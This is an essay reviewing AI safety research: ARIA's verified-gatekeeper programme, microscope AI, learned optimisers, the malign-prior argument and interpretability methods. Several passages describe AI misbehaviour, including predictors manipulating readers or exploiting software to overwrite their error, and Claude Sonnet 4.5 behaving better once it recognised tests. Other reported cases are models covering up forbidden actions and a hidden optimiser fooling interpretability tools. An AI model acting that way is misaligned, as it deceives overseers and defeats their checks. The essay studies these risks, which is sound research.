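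ARIA's stated reasons for the cancellation are the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI, not that a gatekeeper failed a test. A funder has an interest in explaining a cancelled grant favourably, but ARIA's account fits what happened to AI models afterwards. Because ARIA cancelled the work that would have applied the idea to frontier AI, the technical case for the idea is about as strong, and as untested, as it was in 2024.

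The political case is weaker. A gatekeeper protects the public from dangerous AI only if the people who run such systems use one, and the programme's leaders no longer expect them to agree to do so in time. A hospital or a grid operator could still use a gatekeeper to protect itself from its own AI, which would be useful but well short of the original aim.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA chose cybersecurity because AI had made attacks easier and proofs are more likely to succeed there. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair bugs, but they have to find every serious bug and install each repair, while an attacker needs only one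 unrepaired bug.

In cybersecurity, a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The world model is also simpler than one of a street or a human body, because an attack over a network arrives as bits through a wire. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be weak evidence that the same methods could handle biology or human behaviour.

Dalrymple's favourite early target was a verified firewall, a program that controls which messages enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages through dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. A firewall with a proof could protect old equipment that is hard to replace.

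In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for work of this kind. It planned to fund three to six teams to build verified software and an independent red team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the teams would build and verify something for six weeks, the red team would attack it for a week, and everyone would spend the last week on the findings and the next target. The red team could watch the whole development process, so it would know far more than most real attackers. ARIA expected each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or about £1.6 million over 15 months, which is roughly half of a typical grant.

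By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million. It says their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. More teams could apply on a rolling basis. The first red-team attacks were originally scheduled for October, but ARIA's programme page listed no results at the start of December. The reports from those attacks should be more informative than the number of theorems the teams prove, because they will show how often the assumptions behind a proof fail.

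Containing AI agents is the target closest to the programme's original purpose. Engineers could run an agent inside a sandbox, a program that limits which files and network connections it can use, and prove that nothing the agent does in software will get it past those limits. They could do this without understanding the agent's neural network. The agent could still do harm with the access it has, or persuade a person to give it more.

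Ammann acknowledges that the programme still depends somewhat on how trustworthy AI models are, because ARIA also wants them to help with specifications and world models. The thesis therefore lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Other groups, and the prospects for frontier AI

ARIA still funds much of the academic work. As of August 2026, 15 of the theory projects were active and seven had closed. Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford is working on formal certification of AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham is working on certificates like the one for the water tank. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey are developing a logic for verified machine learning. Outside the programme, the Alignment Research Center works on estimating what neural networks will do, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is developing a predictive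 system without goals of its own.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus concluded that formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about frontier AI systems, and that is still true at the end of 2026. The past year's large successes are proofs about mathematics and conventional software. The year's neural network verification competition included networks with up to 138 million parameters, but its largest task concerned only slight changes to a picture.

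Ammann is cautious even about smaller networks. The May thesis says it may not be feasible to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It describes learned certificates, which have worked for a pendulum and other small systems, as more promising.

Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who worked on the libraries project, had also worked on the 2024 compact proofs, which gave only loose guarantees even for very small transformers. Two years later, with Claude's help, they and their colleagues could prove exact properties of real software. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and AI improved a great deal in between, but conventional code is also easier to reason about. Programmers divide it into parts with specific jobs, and a prover can often find a simple fact about each part. Training a neural network doesn't necessarily produce parts like these.

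## How would microscope AI work, and why might it be safer than an agent?

Microscope AI doesn't require proof that a model's actions are safe, because the model takes no actions. Nobody has fully specified the proposal, which consists of a few paragraphs in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and a short chapter by Hubinger. Much of the argument about its safety comes from blog posts about predictors in general.

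### From a prediction to a finding

A predictive model learns by guessing parts of its data that the trainers have hidden, such as the next word of a sentence or the date a patient went home. To guess well, it has to find patterns. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a film of a falling rock. A model that predicts the picture a few seconds ahead has to learn that the rock stops when it reaches the ground.

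Someone using a microscope wants the regularity, not the guess. Suppose a hospital's model turned out to calculate a patient's recovery time like this:

days = 4 + 0.05 × age + 3 × (low iron and high calcium)

The bracket is 1 for patients with both conditions and 0 for everyone else. For a 60-year-old with both, an oracle would answer "10 days". A doctor who asked for thousands of forecasts might eventually notice that some patients take three days longer than expected, but someone reading the formula would see it immediately. A real network has millions of weights and no labelled terms, so finding such a formula is the hard part.

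The doctors would still need a trial to find out whether iron tablets speed up recovery. The formula shows only that the combination is associated with slower recovery, and some other illness might cause both the blood values and the delay.

Olah's contrast between using Google Translate and studying the knowledge inside it also matters for safety, because training shapes a system's outputs. Byrnes points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, trains the world model and its outputs as one unit. Predictive training mostly produces knowledge of the world, and people then build a separate interface to it. A linguist who studies a translator's internals is looking at something that was not trained to please or persuade them.

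### The argument for safety

An agent may learn to manipulate people because its training rewards results, and manipulation sometimes gets results. A microscope AI is trained to predict data, and its score doesn't depend on what people later do with the knowledge they find in it. Training should therefore give it no tendency to mislead them. It also can't carry out a plan, because it takes no actions.

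Preventing a model from acting protects people less than it seems to, because researchers who pick up a false belief from the model and act on it can do as much damage as an agent would. The argument that microscope AI is safer therefore depends mostly on the claim that the model has no reason to mislead anyone.

Byrnes argues that microscope AI is safe because the system doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. A system that never predicts how readers will react can't choose an output to manipulate them. No agent can meet this condition, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict how its motors will change its position. An oracle might meet it, depending on how its developers built it, so on this view a microscope isn't the only way to get a safe predictor.

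But a very good predictor may be unable to meet the condition if it is taken literally. A model trained on recent writing about AI would learn that researchers inspect models, and could predict what they do with the results. Byrnes gives a more careful version in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), which is that no step in the computation should be more likely to happen because of its expected effects outside the program. Such a program would run the same way, for the same reasons, if it were completely cut off from the outside world.

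Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as it doesn't choose the answers because of those effects. This is more realistic than requiring the predictor to be ignorant of the consequences, but harder to check, because an inspector would have to find out why the model computes something as well as what it computes.

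### Does training reward manipulation?

*Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, 2019) explains why ordinary predictive training would tend to discourage a network from answering one training question slightly wrongly to make the next much easier, even if its error rose by 1 on the first question and fell by 10 on the second. Training corrects the network for each question separately. On the first question, it weakens whatever caused the extra error. On the second, it strengthens whatever produced the right answer, and many parts of the network can do that once the question is easy. The part that caused the first error is therefore penalized for all of it but gets only a share of the credit for the second answer. Reinforcement learning differs because it gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

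Demski describes these ideas as very rough intuitions and reports no experiment. One exception is that if the same part of the network both sets up the trick and exploits it, training might reinforce the combination, though Demski expects this to be fragile.

The case is stronger when the answers already exist. GPT-3 learned from text that people had mostly written years earlier, and its guesses could not change the next word. Byrnes adds that the usual training method, backpropagation, gives some protection even if a network tampers with the stored answers, for example by a Rowhammer attack on the computer's memory. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error through the network's intended arithmetic, which doesn't include the attack. Later training would therefore be as likely to drop the attack as to keep it, whereas a method that tried random changes and kept whatever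 lowered the error would preserve it.

People can undo this protection by acting on what they read while the model is still learning. In Byrnes's example, investors secretly watch a model's expectations about share prices. When it expects a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, and the price sometimes rises anyway. Forecasts of a rise therefore turn out right more often, so the model gradually stops predicting falls and learns to make self-fulfilling prophecies, although nobody rewarded it for moving the market.

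One remedy is to end training permanently before anyone inspects the model, which suits a microscope well. If training continues, people can avoid acting on the findings in ways that affect the model's future data, or they can add what they read and did to the data so that the model learns the true cause. Ending training works for a subject like chemistry, whose laws stay the same. But a microscope for the economy would need new data every year, and that data would reflect decisions people had based on the previous model.

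*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) describes a further problem in interactive settings. Some predictors might score a possible answer by the plausibility of the scenario that would follow from it. They would then rate an answer as less likely if it would lead people to do something to which the model assigns a low probability. Two years later, Byrnes considered this an ordinary reasoning error that would probably fade as the system learned, but it still shows that a system's outputs can depend on their consequences even when training never rewarded those consequences.

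Today's chatbots don't satisfy the premise about rewards. After training them to predict text, developers usually train them further to give answers that human evaluators prefer, which Bengio and colleagues say rewards outputs for their effects on people. The safety argument therefore applies better to a model trained only to predict text. Even that model might be a problem, because Bengio and colleagues think it could learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, along with human writing.

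### Predicting people who plan

Suppose a model learns to predict the order in which a courier will visit the day's addresses. With ten stops there are about 3.6 million possible orders, and an experienced courier picks one of the shortest. The model can't memorise the answer for every set of addresses, so to predict well on a new set, it has to solve the optimisation problem of finding a short route itself.

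Human writing is full of similar cases, such as chess games, business plans and military campaigns. Hubinger thinks any world model able to answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run some kind of optimisation. Developers could make the model unable to answer such questions, have it estimate the answers without optimising, or find some other way to make answering them safe.

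A model that couldn't answer such questions would be much less useful. An economic model, for example, would miss much of how the economy works if it couldn't work out what a company would do to raise its profits. The loss would be smaller in natural science, where processes such as protein folding don't involve planning. Hubinger describes a related proposal, STEM AI, which trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He suggests that leaving people out would make unwanted optimisation easier to prevent, because modelling an agent may make a model more like an agent itself.

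In familiar cases, the courier model might estimate routes without optimisation by using learned rules of thumb, such as finishing one neighbourhood before starting the next. But these rules would sometimes miss the route the courier finds, so the model would predict less accurately.

The courier model's search also seems harmless. It finds a route, the model reports it as a prediction, and the search ends. A search would be dangerous if the model used it to choose its own outputs for their effects on the world. In Hubinger's version of microscope AI, developers must stop if they find any optimisation, even a harmless search. This is stricter than safety seems to require, but it means inspectors don't have to decide whether an objective is harmless. It also means a good model of human affairs might never pass the inspection, even if the tools could detect optimisation reliably.

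### Could training produce an optimiser anyway?

Demski stresses that the argument about manipulation doesn't rule out a learned optimiser. That argument relied on different parts of a network competing for the reward, but a learned optimiser is one coherent structure, so it can accept the downsides of a strategy and also get most of the benefit. It doesn't need to manipulate the training data either. It could answer accurately throughout training while having an objective that leads to different behaviour later.

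The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Demski's post, described one way this might happen. Training could produce an optimiser whose goal is to minimise the number stored in the computer's memory as its error. At first, the best way to do that is to predict accurately. A much more capable version might find an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the number.

Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training should favour objectives that are simple to represent. Evolution, for instance, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA. Wei Dai replied that a simple objective would lead to slightly worse predictions than a direct concern for the stored error, so training might eventually replace it, given varied enough data and enough computing power. Neither side had an experiment to settle the matter.

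A microscope would at least give such an optimiser few opportunities. An agent with a hostile objective can send messages and run programs, whereas a model on a computer with no network connection can affect the outside world mainly through what the people studying it come to believe. To deceive them, its internals would have to produce misleading results in their interpretability tools. That would be difficult but not impossible, and switching the model off wouldn't remove a misleading pattern from its weights. Many interpretability tools also have to run the model to record its activity.

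Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They require "consequence-invariant" training, which depends only on a fixed dataset and the model's starting assumptions, not on what happens after people use the predictions. They also argue that a serious disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose it took 30 such errors, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 30 would be 1 in 10^30.

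The actual proof replaces this simple independence assumption with two conditions. It shows that a dangerous predictor is improbable if coordinated errors are rare among the networks training could start from, and if training doesn't favour such errors much by accident. A learned optimiser is the main reason to doubt those conditions, because a single structure with a hostile objective could produce all 30 errors together. The proof clarifies what researchers would have to establish about training, but they haven't yet established it for a real system.

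### The malign-predictor argument

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind heuristic arguments, suggested in 2016 that even an ideal predictor might give answers that serve someone else's goals. Mark Xu sets out the argument step by step in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, is a theoretical method for predicting any sequence of data. It takes every possible computer program, keeps those whose output matches the data so far, and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

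Suppose someone uses this method to predict what a particular person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room, but it would need a very long description of both. A shorter program might contain only the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. It would simulate all of history, then pick out what the person types. Another program might simulate a different universe with even simpler laws, in which intelligent beings evolve and build their own simulation of our world.

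Xu guesses that such a universe would take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Any program that fits everything known about an important decision would probably be at least a million bytes long, so the extra universe might add very little to its length.

The beings in that universe would have goals. If they realised that someone elsewhere was relying on these predictions, they could predict accurately for a long time to gain influence. Then, at an important moment, they could give a false prediction that led the person to do what the beings wanted.

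A program that predicts well and later cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well because, as Xu points out, it contains no instruction to cheat. It specifies simple laws, and the beings that evolve under them come up with the plan on their own.

Another objection is that the beings couldn't know which feature of their universe the program reads as its output. Christiano answers, in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, that they could send the same message in many ways at once, for example by arranging matter in giant patterns or running experiments at extreme energies. He thinks it possible, rather than likely, that the argument applies to the AI people will actually build, and he doesn't present the scenario as a realistic forecast.

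Hubinger replies that the argument depends on a limit no computer can reach, because the Solomonoff prior takes account of every program, including those that never finish, and no algorithm can compute it. A predictor with realistic resources might be completely safe. Hubinger leaves that question open, but adds that tools able to detect and prevent all optimisation would solve the problem anyway.

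*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) develops the point about computation by arguing that a useful predictor has to favour programs that run quickly, and simulating an entire universe is an extremely slow way to predict someone's typing. Although the beings could influence the ideal predictor, they can't compute what it will do, and a practical predictor that they could understand would give their slow universe hardly any weight.

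One commenter on this post replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a government panel can guess which advice ministers will trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter also argued that real predictors aren't perfectly efficient, so they may come to contain a better prediction algorithm with goals of its own. This is the problem of learned optimisers again. It doesn't depend on another universe, and Hubinger's point about uncomputability doesn't address it.

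The original argument still has defenders, but few of its steps are easy to test. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), whose author had previously rejected the argument, concludes that it isn't obviously flawed but that the ideal predictor probably isn't malign in practice. For microscope AI, the more ordinary worry about learned optimisers deserves more weight, because it concerns networks that people can train. A microscope might also help with that worry, since someone who could follow how a model reached a prediction might notice that something inside it was pursuing a goal.

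### What people might do with the knowledge

A harmless model can contain dangerous knowledge. If a model has learned to predict which molecules are poisonous, its internals may show what makes a molecule deadly, which both a doctor and a poisoner could use. A gatekeeper could block a dangerous action, but microscope AI by itself does not restrict its readers. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument.

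The knowledge could also speed up AI development. Olah accepts that better interpretability probably would, but expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. Olah is mainly unsure whether researchers who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search can. If they can, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also move towards systems they understand. If they can't, interpretability will cause neither change. Even if researchers do move towards systems they understand, developers could use what they learn to build more capable agents.

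Discoveries about other subjects might have a similar effect. Hubinger warns that STEM AI could produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer, because a model that knows nothing about people can't help much with aligning AI to human goals. Microscope AI doesn't have to be limited in this way, and Hubinger hopes it could teach people how to build other systems safely. But if developers limited it to natural science to avoid modelling people who plan, they would face the same problem.

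## What would interpretability have to deliver for microscope AI?

For microscope AI to work, interpretability must let people learn something true and useful from the model. In Hubinger's version, it must also let them confirm that the model contains no learned optimiser. People can make a useful discovery by understanding only part of the model, but to rule out a learned optimiser they have to search all of it.

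In the hospital example, doctors might find the pattern of low iron and high calcium and confirm it in a trial. Their finding would be valid even if they never understood the other 99% of the network, but a learned optimiser could be anywhere in the part they didn't understand.

### What it takes to read out a finding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse-engineering a network into splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A microscope needs faithful descriptions, meaning ones that match what the model really computes. Faithfulness is hard to establish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title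 refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. They had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

One test of whether a description is faithful is to change the part of the network being described and see whether the output changes as the description predicts. Another is to run the same method on a random network. If the explanations look just as good there, their looking good is no evidence that they describe the trained network faithfully.

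The most valuable findings may involve concepts that have no name. Suppose the hospital's model groups patients by a blood property that no textbook describes. A person labelling this feature might call it "kidney disease" because most of the patients who activate it have that disease, and so miss the discovery. Researchers can test a label by giving it to someone who has not seen the model and asking them to predict how strongly the feature will activate for new patients. Large errors would show that the label is too crude.

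Microscope AI requires researchers to recover circuits as well as features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a circuit as a set of features linked by weights. Doctors already know about iron and calcium, so learning that the model has a feature for each would not help them. The discovery is that low iron and high calcium together add three days to a patient's recovery. To test whether they have understood this relation, researchers could switch off the low-iron feature inside the model. If they have, the forecast should fall by three days for patients with both low iron and high calcium and stay the same for everyone else.

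Finally, people have to be able to learn the result. Olah imagines interpretability as a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can understand. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines. A team of engineers could look things up in it, but no doctor could memorize it. The test is whether people who have studied a finding make better decisions without the model. Researchers have tried this with chess players.

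### A network that people can read

The best-known success is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It learned to add almost all the other pairs correctly, and the researchers worked out how it does so.

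The network turns each number into an angle. It picks a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the network does this with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The sine has a similar identity. The network uses both results to score each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum.

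One frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14 and the sum 50 + 80, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 17. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rises and falls regularly as the input numbers increase. They then found that the weights leading from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the total left over. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula that uses a single frequency.

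The most convincing evidence came from altering the network. When the team replaced the activity of those 433 neurons with the values from the formula, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the error. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70%, so the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harming the network's performance.

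The experiment also shows why someone might study a model's internals instead of its answers. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it still did badly on new pairs for thousands of passes after that. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric algorithm was already forming during this period, although the network's answers did not yet show it.

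Later work refined this account. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza". A single network can also run several algorithms at once. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve the task without using the trigonometric identities. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from addition to other group operations. But even for addition, a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers.

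Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a network that does addition is about as faithful as any so far. But nobody learned anything new about addition from it, and the researchers already knew the mathematics they were looking for. They also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have usually had trouble saying what a single neuron in a language model does. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

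Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, each as a direction: "dog" is (1, 0), "car" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is involved in all three, so its activity alone reveals little about which concepts are present. If the neurons' activations are (1.5, 0.87), the layer could be representing dog at strength 2 and car at strength 1. It could also be representing dog at 3, car at 2 and tax at 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out.

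A sparse autoencoder prefers the shorter description. It represents the layer's activity as a sum of features, and its training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

Both descriptions reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the total strength is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value produces fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the directions on its own from many examples of the model's activity. People or other language models then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most.

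The preference for short descriptions is an assumption about how networks store concepts. Where it is wrong, the autoencoder will still produce features, and many may look sensible. A sparse autoencoder also lists only the concepts active at one point in the network and doesn't show how the model uses them.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic developed attribution graphs to find the relations between features. Each graph traces how a model gets from a single prompt to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, then removed the features that hardly mattered and grouped similar ones by hand.

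In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently worked out the state as a separate step, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

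This improves on a list of concepts because it shows a relation and tests it. However, the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes uninterpretable "error nodes" that stand for the difference. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they do not explain why it attended to one word and not another.

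In the earlier layers, the way Lindsey and colleagues alter features guarantees that other features will respond as the graph predicts, so agreement there is not evidence that the graph is correct. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output, as in the Sacramento example.

A success rate of a quarter would be good enough for reading out knowledge if the successes included something new. But an attribution graph explains only one answer to one prompt, and a scientist usually wants a general rule. To learn whether the model finds every capital the way it does in the Dallas graph, researchers would have to compare graphs for many prompts.

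### Why the leading teams lowered their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its members later concluded that they had been wrong to measure progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, because it was unclear how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. For instance, they expected a classifier built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was mostly false. The autoencoders also performed poorly when researchers used them to try to remove knowledge from a model.

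Simpler methods often did as well as sparse autoencoders. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

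These results matter less for microscope AI than they first appear to, because its purpose is to find the unexpected. Sparse autoencoders did badly on tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, since they could then collect examples of it and look for it directly. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers have used them to discover that models have internal features for whether they have information about a person or thing.

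The team's other three complaints are more serious. It sees no sign that the approximation errors will go away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, which makes the disabled part look unimportant. And a modern agent's behaviour depends on long chains of written reasoning and many tool calls, not on one pass through the network. A microscope that never acts would avoid much of the third problem, but not the first two. These problems help explain why the team changed direction in December 2025, when it described near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach.

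Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a new kind of sparse autoencoder. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported a new version of the Jacobian lens that was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens translates the activity in a middle layer into words by estimating how that activity affects what the model goes on to write. But because its output consists of words from the model's vocabulary, it is poorly suited to concepts that have no word.

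By December the team had also lowered its aims. Lindsey explains that it now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

The two teams' reasons differ. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering, while Lindsey mainly stresses how urgently people need help with present systems. Neither reason shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible. But the effect on microscope AI is much the same, because both teams now concentrate on what a model is doing, while a microscope's users would want to know what the model has learned about a subject such as blood chemistry.

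### Do concepts become clearer as models improve?

Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human-level capability. Very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are hard to, and Olah conjectured that these lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and so rely on confused ones. More capable models would have clearer concepts, up to about human level. Beyond that, the concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien to people. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than its weaker predecessor AlexNet.

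*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the most optimistic recent evidence. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early studies, now thinks they misread some of their main evidence for superposition. In 2023, an automated study at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. From preliminary checks of the more recent Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

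Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things may have started with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If many neurons develop this way, researchers could study them directly, without an autoencoder and the errors it introduces.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of them did, with no change in its size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, but not confused ones. These results support Olah's prediction that better models would be readable, but not his reason for it. Poor design, rather than lack of capacity, seems to have made the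 neurons hard to interpret, so there is less reason to expect models to keep getting clearer as they become more capable.

The difference between 1.7% and 90% also reflects better tools and different standards, and Cammarata presents the whole account as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people predict what models do in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not fit on a strange prompt.

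The other half of the conjecture, about alien concepts, is harder to assess because checking neurons against ordinary text will mostly turn up ordinary concepts. If a model had learned a concept about protein folding that people don't have, the neurons representing it might rarely be active on other subjects, and a person might give them the nearest familiar label.

A case from arithmetic suggests that some concepts may look alien only because researchers analyze them with the wrong mathematics. Researchers who examined networks that multiply modulo a prime did not find the neat set of frequencies seen for addition, and concluded that multiplication used a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that their mathematics was wrong for the problem. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 9 by 27, one can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents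 to get 3⁵, or 243, and take the remainder after dividing by 113, which is 17. The network does something equivalent, so multiplication becomes addition of exponents, and the familiar frequencies appear once the numbers are sorted by exponent.

Number theorists have known this trick for centuries, so someone could recognise it. If the concept were one that no human field had developed, people would have to invent the right mathematics without knowing in advance that there was anything to find. Hubinger suggests that the decline beyond human level might disappear if the person reading the model had help from other AI systems.

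### AI agents as readers

Researchers will probably need some such help. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP layers. One person working full-time would need about 137 years to spend ten minutes on each, not counting the time to study how they interact. Interpreting attribution graphs also takes a lot of manual work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that groups a graph's features by testing how they respond to related prompts. On two graphs about capital cities, an average of 53% of the influence on the answer ran entirely through features that people could interpret, and the rest involved error nodes.

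AI agents go further, because they can form a hypothesis, test it with an experiment and revise it. The DeepMind team reports that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to do, and Cammarata wants agents to test explanations on a large scale. Microscope AI would then involve agents, which it was meant to avoid.

How much that matters depends on what the agents are asked to find. If an agent reports that the Texas features lead to "Austin", a short program can swap in the California features and check whether the answer changes. Researchers can then discard a false report with little wasted effort. The agent also has a narrow job and could work on a closed network with only the tools for inspecting the model. People would not have to trust the agent's reports, but they would still need to secure that network and check the experiments.

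If an agent reports that it found no optimiser, however, no quick experiment can confirm this, and a careless or hostile agent would send the same report. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception in other models. Their best results beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, but the methods were judged on public benchmarks. The paper cites an argument that automated research can be dangerous where success depends on fallible human judgement, because errors then pass unnoticed. The search for a learned optimiser depends on that kind of judgement. If people already had an agent they could trust to do the search honestly, they would have less need for microscope AI.

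### Ruling out a learned optimiser

Labelling a model's neurons would not be enough for a certificate. If researchers could explain all but 2% of the positive and negative cases for neurons in Qwen3-32B, about 65,000 cases would remain unexplained, over a hundred times the number of neurons in the whole addition network. Even a complete set of labels would not be enough, because an optimiser might consist entirely of neurons with harmless-sounding labels, such as "this is a test" and "the user will approve". The danger would come from how those neurons work together, which current tools can recover for only some prompts.

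Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as optimisation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The model had planned possible endings and then written towards one. Developers have trained Haiku to do more than predict text, so this does not prove that a pure predictor would plan. But if choosing a rhyme counts as searching for ways to reach an objective, the model would fail Hubinger's strict rule. Otherwise, inspectors would need a way to tell harmless planning from dangerous planning.

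In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that auditing models for deception by reading their internals was infeasible, and that other ways to prevent deception were more practical. Segerie also thought that complete success at interpretability would still leave people in danger. The usual reply is that even rough interpretability is useful, and events since then support it. Researchers studying Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, even though they understood very little of the network. Cammarata would add that the internals are much more readable than anyone thought in 2023.

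Both replies are good reasons to continue the research, but they do not answer Segerie on the point that matters for a certificate, because a partial reading is enough to find one problem or one new fact. The DeepMind team, which defends partial interpretability, agrees that a nearly complete account is a long way off.

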